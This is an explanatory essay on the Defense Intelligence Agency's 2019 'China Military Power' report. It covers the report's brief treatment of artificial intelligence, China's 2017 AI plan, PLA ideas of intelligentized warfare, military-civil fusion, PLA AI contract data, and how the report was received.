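# The Defense Intelligence Agency's 2019 report "China Military Power" and what it says about AI and emerging technology

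## What is the report, and what does it say about China's military?

*China Military Power: Modernizing a Force to Fight and Win* is an unclassified survey of China's armed forces by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the US Defense Department's agency for intelligence on foreign militaries. The agency released it on 15 January 2019. The report covers the goals that China's leaders have set for their forces, the organization and weapons of each service, and the industry and infrastructure that support them. It mentions artificial intelligence only in passing.

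China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Chinese Communist Party, not to the state. Dan Taylor, a senior DIA analyst, emphasized this when the report came out, according to Garamone's Pentagon news story *DIA’s China Military Power Report Details Leaders’ Strategy*. Xi Jinping, the party's leader, commands the PLA as chairman of the Central Military Commission, its high command. Political officers serve at every level, partly to manage personnel and partly to keep the force loyal to the party.

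### How DIA made it

The preface to the China report names *Soviet Military Power* as its model. DIA published that unclassified overview of Soviet forces in 1981, and it appeared in eight languages. According to the press release of 15 January (Defense Intelligence Agency, 2019), the agency had decided about two years earlier to produce such overviews again. The first new volume, on Russia, came out in June 2017. The release describes a series about near-peer competitors and lesser challengers such as Iran and North Korea. It lists the public first among the intended readers, ahead of US leaders, national security professionals and partner nations.

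The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote *China Military Power* (2019) for the public, so the report leaves out classified information. Its catalog entry lists 125 numbered pages, the last thirteen of which hold the references. The report's 328 notes cite public sources. DIA stopped adding new information in November 2018, two months before the report's release.

An outsider can therefore check much of the survey, which is unusual for an intelligence agency's work. But dozens of the notes cite earlier Pentagon reports on China's military. In those cases one part of the Defense Department is citing another, which adds little independent support. DIA's analysts presumably avoided writing anything that contradicted their classified information, but readers cannot tell which sentences that information strongly supports and which rest on the cited source alone.

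### The other China report

Those earlier Pentagon reports belong to an annual series that readers easily confuse with the DIA survey. The series is formally titled *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, but hardly anyone uses that title. It is commonly called the "China Military Power Report," as in Erickson (2025), *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, and that name is almost identical to the DIA survey's title. Current references to "the China Military Power Report" probably mean the annual report.

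The Office of the Secretary of Defense (the department now uses "Secretary of War"), which is the department's civilian leadership, produces the Pentagon's annual report. DIA, an intelligence agency within the department, produced "China Military Power."

The two reports also have different origins. Congress has required the annual report since it passed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000, according to The Edge Singapore, a business news outlet. Lawmakers get a classified version and the public gets an unclassified one. The preface to the latest edition, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Report to Congress on Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic* (2025), opens by noting that Congress has directed the work for twenty-five years. DIA, by its own account, chose to publish its report, and it had no yearly deadline for revisiting its judgments about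 China.

A yearly report can track change, and Erickson describes the 2025 edition as a concise review of new developments that mostly skips general background. DIA's survey is largely general background, so it suits a reader who wants to know how the PLA became the force it was in late 2018, but it has become dated since then.

### From the Gulf War to Xi's reforms

The modern part of DIA's account begins with the Gulf War in early 1991, when a US-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's large army in about six weeks, using precision weapons and forces that shared information quickly. Chinese officers watched closely. DIA writes that the war gave the PLA "stark lessons regarding the lethal effectiveness of information-enabled weapons and forces", above all in mobility and precision strike. The war showed that a large army with older equipment and poor communications was vulnerable, and the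 PLA was also large and had older equipment.

The Soviet Union collapsed the same year. According to DIA, Chinese leaders concluded that they had a "period of strategic opportunity" and would not face a major military conflict before 2020. They used this time to build up the economy and the armed forces. They changed how the PLA bought weapons, and they set up scientific and technical programs to strengthen the defense industry and reduce its dependence on foreign arms. The PLA created a corps of noncommissioned officers, the experienced sergeants Western armies rely on, and began recruiting university graduates who could run modern equipment. It adopted the American practice of realistic training. It also looked for gaps in US defenses and shaped its forces and doctrine to exploit them.

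Much of this falls under informatization, the PLA's term for becoming a force that fights through networks, sensors and shared data. A satellite, radar or drone finds a target, a network carries the location to a commander, and the commander assigns it to whichever unit in any service can hit it soonest. Tanks and ships still matter, but their value depends on the connections between them, so those connections become targets too. Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China’s Military Reform*, describes a related PLA idea, "system destruction warfare," in which the side that keeps its own systems working while wrecking the enemy's is more likely to win.

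Wuthnow cites a PLA senior colonel who wrote that commanders in past wars spent 85 percent of their time processing information and 15 percent thinking about operations, and that a networked command system would reverse those shares. The exact figures may not be reliable, but they show that the PLA wanted informatization to bring faster and better decisions as well as better weapons.

A military organized around separate services and dominated by ground forces was badly suited to fighting this way. Xi began reforms in late 2015 to address this problem, and they take up much of DIA's account. He removed the service headquarters from the operational chain of command and left them to recruit, train and equip forces. Five new theater commands took over command in war, each with a joint commander who plans and fights with units from all the services in one region. Xi also broke up the four general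 departments that had run the PLA since the Cold War, which Wuthnow calls "corruption-prone power centers", and gave their work to smaller offices under the Central Military Commission. The reforms also aimed to draw more on civilian resources through changes to acquisition, mobilization and logistics, which DIA calls civil-military integration.

The PLA also shrank by about 300,000 personnel. Garamone's news story puts the active-duty force after the cut at about 3 million, while China's government puts it at 2 million. The larger number probably includes reserves or paramilitary police, though Garamone does not explain it.

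The reforms' most novel creation was the Strategic Support Force, which Xi set up in December 2015. It brought together capabilities that had been scattered across the PLA and organized them into two branches, one for space and the other for cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. In 2018, DIA considered it a central piece of the new PLA. Xi dissolved it in April 2024. Mulvaney's *The PLA's New Information Support Force* relays the official announcement, which lists separate Aerospace, Cyberspace and Information Support Forces alongside the older logistics force. Wuthnow notes that Xi had not undone any of his other military reforms.

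Xi set deadlines for the larger program. By 2020 the PLA was to finish mechanizing, which means equipping its units with modern vehicles and machines, and to make major progress on informatization. It was to be essentially modern by 2035 and a "world-class" military by midcentury. Xi never defined "world-class", so it is hard to judge whether the PLA has met that goal. All of these goals serve what Chinese leaders call the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", and Taylor described military strength as a key component of the "comprehensive national power" that the party wants to build.

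This list does not include 2027, the date that now dominates American discussion. Chinese leaders made that year, the hundredth anniversary of the PLA's founding, a military milestone only after the DIA report appeared. Wuthnow writes that, according to US officials, Xi has told the PLA to be better prepared by then for combat against Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. The DIA report covers Taiwan prominently, but without that deadline.

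### What it costs

Larger budgets made the program possible. DIA calculates that China raised the PLA's budget by an average of 10 percent a year from 2000 to 2016, enough to more than quadruple it.

China announced an official military budget of $170.4 billion for 2018. DIA judged that total military-related spending "probably exceeded" $200 billion. Taylor told reporters that the total was roughly $200 billion, or about 1.4 percent of China's gross domestic product, but cautioned that an exact number was impossible because of a lack of transparency.

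US intelligence agencies use "probably" to mean a likelihood of roughly 55 to 80 percent, so DIA allowed for a substantial chance that the total was lower. "More than $200 billion" is also a lower bound rather than a best estimate, and the actual sum could be slightly or far higher. People who repeat the figure as a measurement omit both qualifications. Dollar totals are only a rough guide to military strength, because soldiers and shipyard workers cost less in China than in the United States.

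### Where DIA found the PLA weak

In the press release, Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then DIA's director, said the PLA was changing from a "defensive, inflexible" ground-based force to a joint, agile one able to operate across the globe. DIA's own list of the PLA's weaknesses gives some idea of how much of that change was still to come in 2018.

Logistics was one constraint on China's military. It had trained for decades to fight at or near China's borders, so it had little practice moving fuel, ammunition and spare parts across oceans, and it had opened its first overseas base, in Djibouti, only in 2017. Without those supplies, its ships and aircraft could not fight for long far from the Chinese coast.

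DIA also found command in China's military too rigid. Officers who wait for approval from above lose the speed that informatization is supposed to provide, however good the network is. New equipment does not solve the political part of this problem. The Communist Party keeps political officers in every unit to secure its control, so it has reasons to be wary of letting junior commanders act on their own judgment.

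Joint warfare, in which the services fight to a single plan, was still a weak point too. This is unsurprising, as the theater commands were less than three years old when DIA closed its research. DIA found that the PLA's exercises had become more realistic since the 1990s but remained partly scripted. An exercise reveals much less about how troops would cope with an enemy if they know roughly what is coming and who is supposed to win, so training was a limited test of the new command structure.

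The PLA has hardly been tested in combat since its war with Vietnam in 1979. The agency's press release links this to "a sense of insecurity" inside the PLA as it tries to become the military of a great power.

Several of these judgments have held up well. More than six years later, Wuthnow found Chinese sources still complaining about poor information-sharing and about software and hardware that did not work together across units. One of those sources is an officer explaining why the new Information Support Force is needed, who had good reason to emphasize past failures. The structural evidence is harder to discount. Space and cyber units in the Strategic Support Force had mostly kept the same jobs and locations, with little coordination between them. After the 2024 reorganization, the commander of the Eastern Theater, who would run a war over Taiwan, still had no space, cyber, information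 or joint logistics forces of his own and would have to get them from elsewhere in the PLA.

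## What does the report say about AI and other emerging technology?

DIA mentions artificial intelligence twice in the report, each time in a list. On page 49 it is one of several disciplines with military uses that China wants to develop. On page 105 it appears alongside neuroscience among research priorities. DIA does not define AI, describe any Chinese military AI system, or compare Chinese AI with anyone else's.

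The day after the release, Anchorage Daily News' *China's advances pose increasing threat to American military dominance, report says* (2019) repeated the page 49 list. Besides AI, the list includes hypersonic missiles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound), nanotechnology, high-performance computing, quantum communications, space systems, autonomous systems and robotics. The mixture is odd because hypersonic missiles are weapons whose tests other countries can watch, while AI is a set of methods that could be used in almost anything else on the list. A reader therefore can't tell from the list what the PLA meant to do with AI.

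### Where the page 49 list comes from

DIA supports the page 49 passage with note 173, which cites the Thirteenth Five-Year Plan of March 2016. Most of this national plan has nothing to do with weapons. The State Council's *13th Five-Year Plan* (2016), in its official English translation, sets targets for rural poverty, old-age insurance and the number of days with good air. The part closest to DIA's list is a box titled "Programs for Sci-Tech Innovation 2030", which names six programs and nine projects. The table compares the box with DIA's list.

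| Discipline in DIA's list | Closest entry in the plan's box |
|---|---|
| Quantum communications | Quantum communications and computing |
| Space systems | Deep space exploration and in-orbit servicing; integrated space-terrestrial information networks |
| Robotics | Smart manufacturing and robotics |
| Autonomous systems | Smart manufacturing and robotics (loosely) |
| Nanotechnology | Key new materials (loosely) |
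| Artificial intelligence | Brain-inspired research; big data (both loosely) |
| High-performance computing | None |
| Hypersonic missiles | None |

Quantum communications, space systems and robotics match well, but the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the box. The box is a small part of a long plan, and DIA may have drawn on other chapters, so the omission doesn't mean Chinese planners were ignoring AI in 2016. Still, a reader who follows the note to find evidence about military AI will instead find brain science and big data listed alongside seed breeding, clean coal and health care.

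*China Military Power* leaves out the coal and seed parts of the program. This is reasonable in a report about armed forces, but it makes the program look more military than it does in the version the State Council published.

The box lists work that "will be carried out", with no test results and no account of how far Chinese laboratories had got. Inclusion can even be a sign of weakness. The first entry is aircraft engines and gas turbines, and engines were among the best-known failings of Chinese military aviation, which had relied on Russian ones for years. That entry is not evidence that China built excellent jet engines in 2016. The passage on AI on page 49 likewise describes what Beijing wanted to be good at, without measuring how good it was.

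The priorities still matter because Chinese ministries, universities and companies pay attention to them, and funding tends to follow them. The State Council expected research and development spending to rise from 2.1 percent of gross domestic product in 2015 to 2.5 percent in 2020, and patents to rise from 6.3 to 12 per 10,000 people. It called the research target "anticipatory", which is weaker than "obligatory", the term it used for the farmland target. Neither figure separates AI from other research, or military work from civilian work.

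DIA gives quantities and ranges for missiles, ships and aircraft. To do something similar for AI, it would have had to name particular systems and say what they could do.

The page 105 list has no note, so readers can't check it in the same way. Its pairing of AI with neuroscience resembles the plan's entry on "brain science and brain-inspired research", a field that includes computing modeled on the brain. DIA's analysts may have taken this list from the same plan and added AI as their own reading of that entry. This is only a guess, but if it is right, both of the report's mentions of AI come from one Chinese document, which was more than two and a half years old when DIA stopped adding information.

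### How China gets technology

DIA says much more about how China acquires technology in general, and its central idea there is the "latecomer advantage". A country that develops a kind of weapon later than others doesn't have to pay for all the designs that failed. It can see which design worked, obtain it, and spend its own research money on adapting and improving it. DIA argues that this let China modernize the PLA for a fraction of what the original weapons cost.

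"China Military Power" describes several ways China obtains designs. It buys some of them. In the 1990s China bought Su-27 fighters from Russia, then assembled them under license, and eventually built its own version with Chinese electronics. Foreign companies that want to sell in China also form joint ventures with Chinese partners, and come under legal or official pressure to share what they know. DIA also accuses China of stealing intellectual property. China funds a growing amount of research at home as well.

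Some of this is openly stated policy. The State Council's plan calls for "primary innovation", innovation that combines existing technologies, and innovation based on "import and assimilation". It also aims to bring in roughly 10,000 highly skilled people from overseas and to send the best young Chinese graduates to leading foreign universities. A public plan is unlikely to mention theft or coercion, so this one neither supports nor weakens DIA's claims about them.

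The latecomer advantage also shrinks as a country catches up. Once it has caught up, it has nobody left to copy and must learn from its own failures. This is presumably one reason the plan emphasizes basic research and "primary" innovation so heavily.

DIA doesn't discuss how any of this applies to AI, and the answer isn't obvious. Jet engine drawings are of limited use to a factory that can't make the alloys. AI researchers in 2018, by contrast, published many of their methods and often their code, so a latecomer could use them without buying or stealing anything. Advanced chips and experienced engineers were harder to get. An analyst could use these facts to argue that China would catch up faster in AI than in engines, or that it would get stuck at a different point.

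### Ahead in some areas, behind overall

According to the report, this approach had brought the PLA to the verge of fielding some of the most modern weapons in the world, and China already led in some areas. *China takes lead in some military tech* (2019), an AFP story, opened with this claim and connected it to the laws on foreign companies. But DIA also estimates that China's defense industry lags its competitors by one to two generations.

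These two judgments can both be true, because one is about particular areas and the other is about an industry as a whole. For example, in 2018 China had a large force of land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, while a treaty with Moscow still barred the United States from having any. China could therefore lead in these missiles without having a better defense industry.

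The estimate of one to two generations is vaguer than it looks, because a generation of weapons has no fixed length. The F-22, the first American stealth fighter of the current generation, entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed about twelve years later, in 2017. That comparison leaves out how well each aircraft flies, how many each side has, and whether the J-20 had the engines its designers wanted. The term means even less for software, because a developer can replace a program in months.

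DIA applies neither judgment to AI. The areas where it says China "already leads the world" do not include AI, which appears in a separate list on page 49. DIA's estimate of the lag concerns the industry that builds conventional weapons.

### Civil-military integration

The PLA would have to get much of its AI from outside the traditional arms industry. Chinese internet companies and universities employed many of the country's AI specialists, while the state-owned defense firms were better at ships and missiles. The relevant part of the report is its account of civil-military integration, the military use of civilian resources. The report mentions the broader national strategy of military-civil fusion only in the title of a work in a note.

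DIA connects civil-military integration to the defense-industry reforms of 2016, which were part of Xi's reorganization of the PLA. In the step most relevant to new technology, Xi moved the Science and Technology Commission, which guides defense research, out of the General Armament Department and placed it directly under the Central Military Commission. The department, one of four that Xi broke up, had mainly bought and managed weapons. After the move, people looking for useful research, including civilian research, had a shorter path to the PLA's high command and no longer had to go through an office with existing weapons programs to protect.

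The report also covers science cities, where a government gathers laboratories, universities and companies in one place so that people will share equipment and ideas, and military researchers will hear about civilian work early. The State Council's plan has similar aims for civilian science. It promises new national laboratories and "comprehensive national science centers", supports Beijing and Shanghai as international centers of innovation, and calls for companies to be the main source of innovation, working with universities, research institutes and government.

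It is hard to judge from an organization chart how much passes through these channels. A company with an excellent image-recognition program may still be useless to the PLA if it lacks a security clearance, or if the PLA won't share the images needed to adapt the program. Military buyers may also prefer the state-owned firms they already know. The reforms show that China's leaders wanted to reduce such obstacles, which were perhaps large enough to require reform.

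DIA also applies the term "civil-military integration" to ordinary transport and logistics. In transport, it means railways, ports, ships and aircraft that serve civilian customers in peacetime and can carry troops and equipment in a war. In logistics, it means getting supplies and services from civilian firms so that the PLA doesn't have to maintain everything itself. This matters because DIA found that the PLA had little practice at supplying itself far from home. A commercial ferry can carry armored vehicles, although it has no defenses and needs a working port at its destination. Because the term is so broad, a sentence about progress in civil-military integration may refer to ordinary transport rather than emerging technology.

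### Command automation, drones and surveillance

The report covers three subjects closely related to AI without using the term. For each, it helps to distinguish automation from autonomy. An automated system follows steps that people set in advance, such as forwarding every radar contact to a certain headquarters, while an autonomous system chooses between courses of action without human approval. The boundary isn't sharp, but a missile-warning display is clearly different from a drone that picks its own target.

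The PLA was installing the Integrated Command Platform, which DIA calls an automated command system, at several levels of its forces. The platform lets units from different services exchange intelligence, logistics information and weather reports over shared networks, as informatization requires. DIA's explanation for the effort, also reported by the Anchorage Daily News, is that Beijing considers control of the "information domain" a prerequisite for victory in modern war.

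The platform moves information, and officers make the decisions. DIA does not claim that the platform acts autonomously. The word "automation" is likely to mislead American readers, because Chinese officers have long used "command automation" for what Western militaries call command, control and communications systems. A shared digital network would help the PLA if it later wanted to add software that recommends decisions, since such software needs machine-readable data. This is an inference, and DIA does not make it.

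**Drones.** DIA describes China's reconnaissance and attack drones and its success in selling armed drones abroad. By 2018, buyers included Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The United States had been reluctant to export comparable aircraft, partly because of an international arrangement that restricts the spread of missiles and large drones. China was not a member of that arrangement, and its drones were cheaper.

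Drones of this kind have automatic functions, such as holding a course, but a crew on the ground follows the video and decides when to fire. DIA does not claim that any Chinese drone selects and attacks targets by itself. Its evidence on exports shows that China could build armed drones that foreign militaries found good enough for the price, which is an industrial achievement but very little evidence of AI capability. The "autonomous systems" in the page 49 list are more relevant to AI, but DIA doesn't connect that phrase to any particular drone.

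The report mentions the use of big data for surveillance in Xinjiang, the northwestern Chinese region that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. Systems of this kind combine records from sources such as cameras, checkpoints and phones, and search them for people the police may want to question or detain. The authorities very likely used AI for some of this, since matching faces across thousands of cameras is impractical without it. Of the three subjects, surveillance is the one in which Chinese authorities were most plausibly using AI on a large scale when DIA wrote the report.

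DIA does not call the surveillance in Xinjiang AI or claim that machines there act on their own. Software can flag a person, and officials then decide what to do, although an official who approves every flag without looking isn't exercising much control. Surveillance in Xinjiang is also a risky guide to the PLA's abilities in war. The police there control the streets, choose where to put the cameras, and have identity photographs of the people they are looking for. An army searching for hidden missile launchers has none of these advantages and faces an opponent trying to fool it.

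## What was known about Chinese military AI that the report left out?

DIA stopped adding information to its report in November 2018. By then, a good deal about China's plans for military AI was publicly available in English. The State Council, China's cabinet, had issued a national AI plan in July 2017, and a complete English translation appeared less than two weeks later. That November, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study devoted to Chinese military AI that ran to more than forty pages, excluding notes.

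### The AI plan of July 2017

Kania was also one of the four translators of the State Council's "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan", which DigiChina published as *Full Translation* (2017). DIA does not mention this plan, in which the State Council calls AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and sets goals for three dates.

| Date | Goal for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
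|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Lead the world generally, as its main center of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

These targets are mostly economic, and none sets a number of weapons or military units. The goals for 2020 do not mention defense. The goals for 2025 include "national defense construction" in a list with medicine, cities and agriculture, and the goals for 2030 include it again.

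Other parts of the plan are more specific. The State Council wants AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and military equipment. It also wants research institutes, universities, companies and arms makers to talk to each other regularly, and technology to pass both ways between civilian and military users. Like the five-year plan that DIA cited, this plan only states intentions, but it is specifically about AI.

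The State Council also assessed China's position in AI, claiming that it led the world in speech and visual recognition and ranked second in scientific papers and patents. It admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, that it was behind in high-end chips, and that its supply of top AI specialists was "far from meeting demand". I would not rely heavily on either the claimed strengths or the admitted weaknesses, since a government has reason to exaggerate its successes in a document like this, as do ministries that want money to exaggerate the gaps. Even so, the assessment distinguishes strong areas of Chinese AI from weak ones, which DIA did not do.

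In the plan, the State Council also wrote openly about surveillance, saying it expected AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and to help maintain social stability. DIA described the use of big data for surveillance in Xinjiang but did not call it AI. It could have cited the plan, a Chinese government source, to connect that surveillance to AI.

### From informatized to intelligentized war

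"Intelligentized warfare" is the PLA's term for the kind of war it expects to follow informatized war. In an informatized force, the network carries reports on an enemy fleet to officers, who work out what to do. In an intelligentized force, software would also sort the reports, estimate what the fleet will do next and propose ways to attack it. It might also direct unmanned aircraft without waiting for an order. The network would still be necessary, but the side whose software used it better would have the advantage.

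The main attraction is speed. The "singularity" in Kania's title is the point at which some PLA thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. At the party congress in October 2017, more than a year before DIA's cutoff, Xi Jinping endorsed the general direction by telling the PLA to speed up "military intelligentization".

On 19 January 2019, four days after the report's release, the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published a fuller statement by Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University. According to an English summary in The Washington Times (2019), Li expects the emphasis in war to move from "systems confrontation" to "algorithms competition".

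Li describes several military uses for AI. In command, it would predict how a battle will develop and find the best way to fight it. It would also remove the confusion caused when people can't process data quickly enough. Earlier warnings and faster decisions would then let an army strike before its enemy is ready. Unmanned aircraft would quickly defeat the most advanced fighters, and autonomous weapons would fight alongside crewed forces. For targeting, Li describes a beetle-sized drone that scans a soldier's face and pierces the skull.

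Most of this is theory. The article is one scholar's essay in an official newspaper. It shows which ideas the PLA was willing to print but does not commit the PLA to buying anything, although *The Washington Times* presented it as the PLA's plans. Li's battlefield example is Russian, an assault in Syria in late 2015 that used ten unmanned ground vehicles and a drone and supposedly killed 70 fighters. The beetle drone closely resembles the fictional weapon in *Slaughterbots*, a short film that campaigners against autonomous weapons released in 2017. Li may have taken the idea from the film, but that is a guess. The claim that robot swarms could exceed the power of a nuclear explosion is hard to take literally.

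China had run some experiments by DIA's cutoff. In June 2017, Chinese state media reported that China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defense firm, had flown a swarm of 119 small drones. The reported flight is evidence that China was working on coordination between drones, but it is much weaker evidence of how a swarm would perform in war, where an enemy would jam the radio links and shoot back.

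In June 2019, again after the report's release, Kania testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the obstacles included talent, data and organization. The State Council had already admitted the talent shortage, and the PLA has to compete for the same people with internet companies that pay far better. Data is a particular problem for a military that has hardly fought since 1979, because software trained on exercises and simulations can learn only what their designers thought to include. Organization matters because software cannot learn from data that units will not share with each other.

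Some people in China also worried about where this might lead. CNAS (2019), published in February, cites a 2018 appeal by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an influential government think tank, to avoid AI arms races between countries. Jack Ma, chairman of Alibaba, said at Davos in January 2019 that competition over AI could lead to war. CNAS (2019) nevertheless concludes that most of China's leaders considered more military use of AI inevitable. In July 2019 the Chinese government took up the PLA's idea in its defense white paper, which described intelligentized war as "on the horizon," suggesting that Beijing did not think it had arrived.

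### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's national strategy for getting civilian technology such as AI into the PLA. It grew out of an older policy, civil-military integration, which *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces to Deng Xiaoping in 1978. Deng encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a central part of defense policy.

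Fusion is more ambitious. Xi wants the civilian and defense sectors to form one "integrated national strategic system", so that the PLA can draw on the whole country's technology and money. He also wants civilian firms to compete for military contracts, because the state-owned arms makers have long been inefficient. Opening up that competition takes administrative work, such as changing the procurement rules that kept newcomers out.

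English translations blur the difference. DigiChina's translators wrote "civil-military integration" in the AI plan where the Chinese text has *junmin ronghe*, which most people now translate as "military-civil fusion". DIA also used the older English name, but applied it to the use of civilian resources for military ends, which is closer to Xi's policy than to Deng's. The report therefore described part of fusion, but left out the rank that Xi had given the strategy and the strategy's connection to AI.

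How well fusion works is disputed. If it works as Xi intends, an advance at a Chinese AI company is potentially an advance for the PLA, and the distinction between civilian and military AI means little. A skeptic would answer that procurement offices may not trust start-ups even with the strategy in place. McFaul and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), write that the past decade's reforms have had "mixed success". They also note that Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public, for unclear reasons, though its goals seem unchanged.

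### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues tested part of this with 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. The PLA awarded these contracts years after the DIA report, but they are some of the best public evidence on whether civilian firms supply it with AI.

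Eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defense ties. CETC, the firm behind the drone swarm, was among the top state-owned winners, along with the aerospace group CASC and the weapons maker NORINCO. But close to three-quarters of the 338 organizations were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

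The contract data give some support to both sides. There are many newcomers, but they averaged only about three contracts each, while the 25 most successful organizations of all kinds won 23 percent of the total. The contracts are also small. The 2,090 notices that give a value add up to $535.5 million, or roughly $256,000 per contract, compared with a military budget of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A contract of that size might buy useful software or a few machines, but not a new command system for a theater.

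The data also excludes classified contracts, and the PLA would presumably give its most sensitive work to firms it already knows, so the public notices may exaggerate the newcomers' share. The category of nontraditional vendors relies on what companies report about themselves, and McFaul and colleagues think many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. It is also unclear whether fusion caused the newcomers' success, since many young companies were selling AI by 2023 and some would probably have sold it to the PLA under any policy.

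The PLA's requests give a better idea of what it wants to buy. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, published in February 2026, describes requests for systems that recognize people by face or gait, tools that recover deleted data, and software that makes or detects deepfakes. The requests are unusually explicit about sensitive capabilities. According to CSET, this is probably because the PLA is trying to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional arms industry, who would not otherwise know what it needs. The requests are evidence of what the PLA needs, but it may never get products that work.

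### Why DIA said so little

Like the DIA report, the Department of Defense's annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2018* (2018), concentrated on other things. Its executive summary does not mention AI and describes a PLA that wants to win "informatized local wars". The Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2018) says the edition focuses on developments during 2017, the year of the AI plan.

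The annual report did cover the route by which AI might reach the PLA. Its special topic on Xi's innovation strategy is introduced with the judgment that commercial science and technology were increasingly influencing China's military modernization. The department also recognized AI's general military importance, listing it in the January 2018 National Defense Strategy among the technologies that were changing war.

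The report does not explain why it gives AI so little space, so any explanation is inference. The November 2018 cutoff is a poor explanation, because by then China's AI plan was sixteen months old and Kania's study was a year old.

The report probably left this material out mainly because of its purpose. DIA modeled it on *Soviet Military Power*, as a survey of forces, and such surveys are organized around things an analyst can count or locate, such as ships, missiles, brigades and headquarters. In 2018 Chinese military AI consisted largely of plans, essays and experiments, so an analyst describing what the PLA could do that year had good reason to write about missiles instead.

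DIA's choice of sources may have reinforced this. Its analysts relied heavily on earlier Pentagon reports, which described informatization at length, and on a five-year plan from 2016. DIA may also have drafted the technology passages before July 2017 and never revised them, but there is no direct evidence for that.

DIA may have known about some Chinese AI systems only from classified information, which could explain why the report names none. But secrecy cannot explain why the report leaves out the AI plan, which DIA could have cited as easily as it cited the 2016 plan.

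## How was the report received, and did it shape later US assessments?

DIA presented the report to reporters at the Pentagon on 15 January 2019. Dan Taylor spoke on the record, and a senior defense intelligence official spoke on condition of anonymity. They talked mostly about missiles and Taiwan. The Pentagon's news story mentions no comments from either of them about Chinese AI, and neither does the Washington Examiner's long account, *Cold War-era treaty allowed China to become world's leader*.

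### What officials and reporters emphasized

The anonymous official was most concerned about the PLA's confidence. China's new weapons were maturing, Xi's reorganization was taking effect, and the troops were becoming more proficient. The official feared that China's leaders would at some point conclude that they could use force in a regional conflict and win. When a reporter asked whether this meant attacking Taiwan, the official said that would be the most concerning case.

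The official also said that China had about 1,200 short-range ballistic missiles and could fire them at Taiwan with very little warning, but that DIA saw no sign it was planning to. The Washington Times (2019) reported on the day of the release that the official thought China was very unlikely to be able to follow the missiles with a successful invasion. The official also told reporters that parity with the United States would take experience, training and better command as well as technology. Garamone quotes an official saying that it is hard to know how effective a cyberattack capability is until someone uses it. That is also true of much military AI, although the official didn't make the comparison.

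The worry about confidence was a forecast of what Chinese leaders might come to believe, which is much harder to check than a count of missiles. DIA's later judgment suggests that the forecast had not come true by 2026. That year, DIA's director, Adams, wrote in a statement to Congress, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing*, that China's leaders probably saw the PLA's capabilities for a Taiwan campaign as improving, but that they remained unsure it could take the island while also dealing with US and allied forces.

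Reporters mostly followed the briefing. Defense News (2019) opened with the PLA's confidence and what it might mean for Taiwan, while The Washington Times opened with Taiwan and the shrinking American lead. The Washington Examiner's headline was about short-range missiles and a Cold War treaty, although the official had connected the treaty to China's lead in medium- and intermediate-range missiles. SpaceWatch.Global, a trade publication, picked out the report's passages on satellites and antisatellite weapons. The Washington Times said the report was 50 pages long, less than half its actual length, so its reporter may have worked mainly from the briefing.

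None of these outlets led with AI. The Anchorage Daily News mentioned it once, in a list of disciplines at the end of its story. The story was apparently a reprint from The Washington Post, so the list probably reached a national audience, but it didn't explain what China was doing with AI.

### Beijing's reply and the charge of alarmism

Hua Chunying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, called the report "extremely unprofessional" and its accusations absurd, and said it reflected a Cold War mentality. She did not specify which parts she meant, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says US claims it uses forced technology transfer to boost military*, so her reply does not help in judging any particular claim.

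Song Zhongping, one of two Chinese military commentators who gave more specific responses, is a former member of the PLA's missile force. He told the newspaper that strict American export bans since 1999 had made it impossible for China to get high-end technology from the United States, so its military development had been mostly self-reliant. His argument addresses only part of DIA's case, because DIA's examples of acquired technology include Russian fighters, which American export bans did not stop.

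Zhou Chenming, a commentator in Beijing, argued that the report was really aimed at Congress, which would not pass the budget for new weapons if the US military claimed to be ahead of everyone. The timing is consistent with his argument, since the Pentagon's 2020 budget request was due the following month. But the report may still be right even if the agency had a motive to exaggerate, and Zhou himself thought that China had overtaken the United States in at least one field, weapons for keeping an enemy's forces out of an area.

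The most hostile American reading of the report came from the left, in the World Socialist Web Site's *Defense Intelligence Agency warns Chinese military is reaching “critical point of confidence”* (2019), which argued that the Pentagon wanted to frighten the public and prepare it for war. It compared the video released with the report to an action movie. It also noted that Patrick Shanahan, the acting defense secretary, had reportedly just told his staff to remember "China, China, China".

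Critics of this kind have a point about the presentation, because the director's remarks about a force operating "across the globe" were more dramatic than the report's analysis. The World Socialist Web Site itself quotes DIA's judgment that the PLA was "still far from" being able to deploy large conventional forces globally. It also cites DIA's estimate that China's arms industry lagged by one to two generations and its finding that China still depended on foreign parts for high-performance jet engines. DIA would have had good reason to leave these out if it had only wanted to cause alarm.

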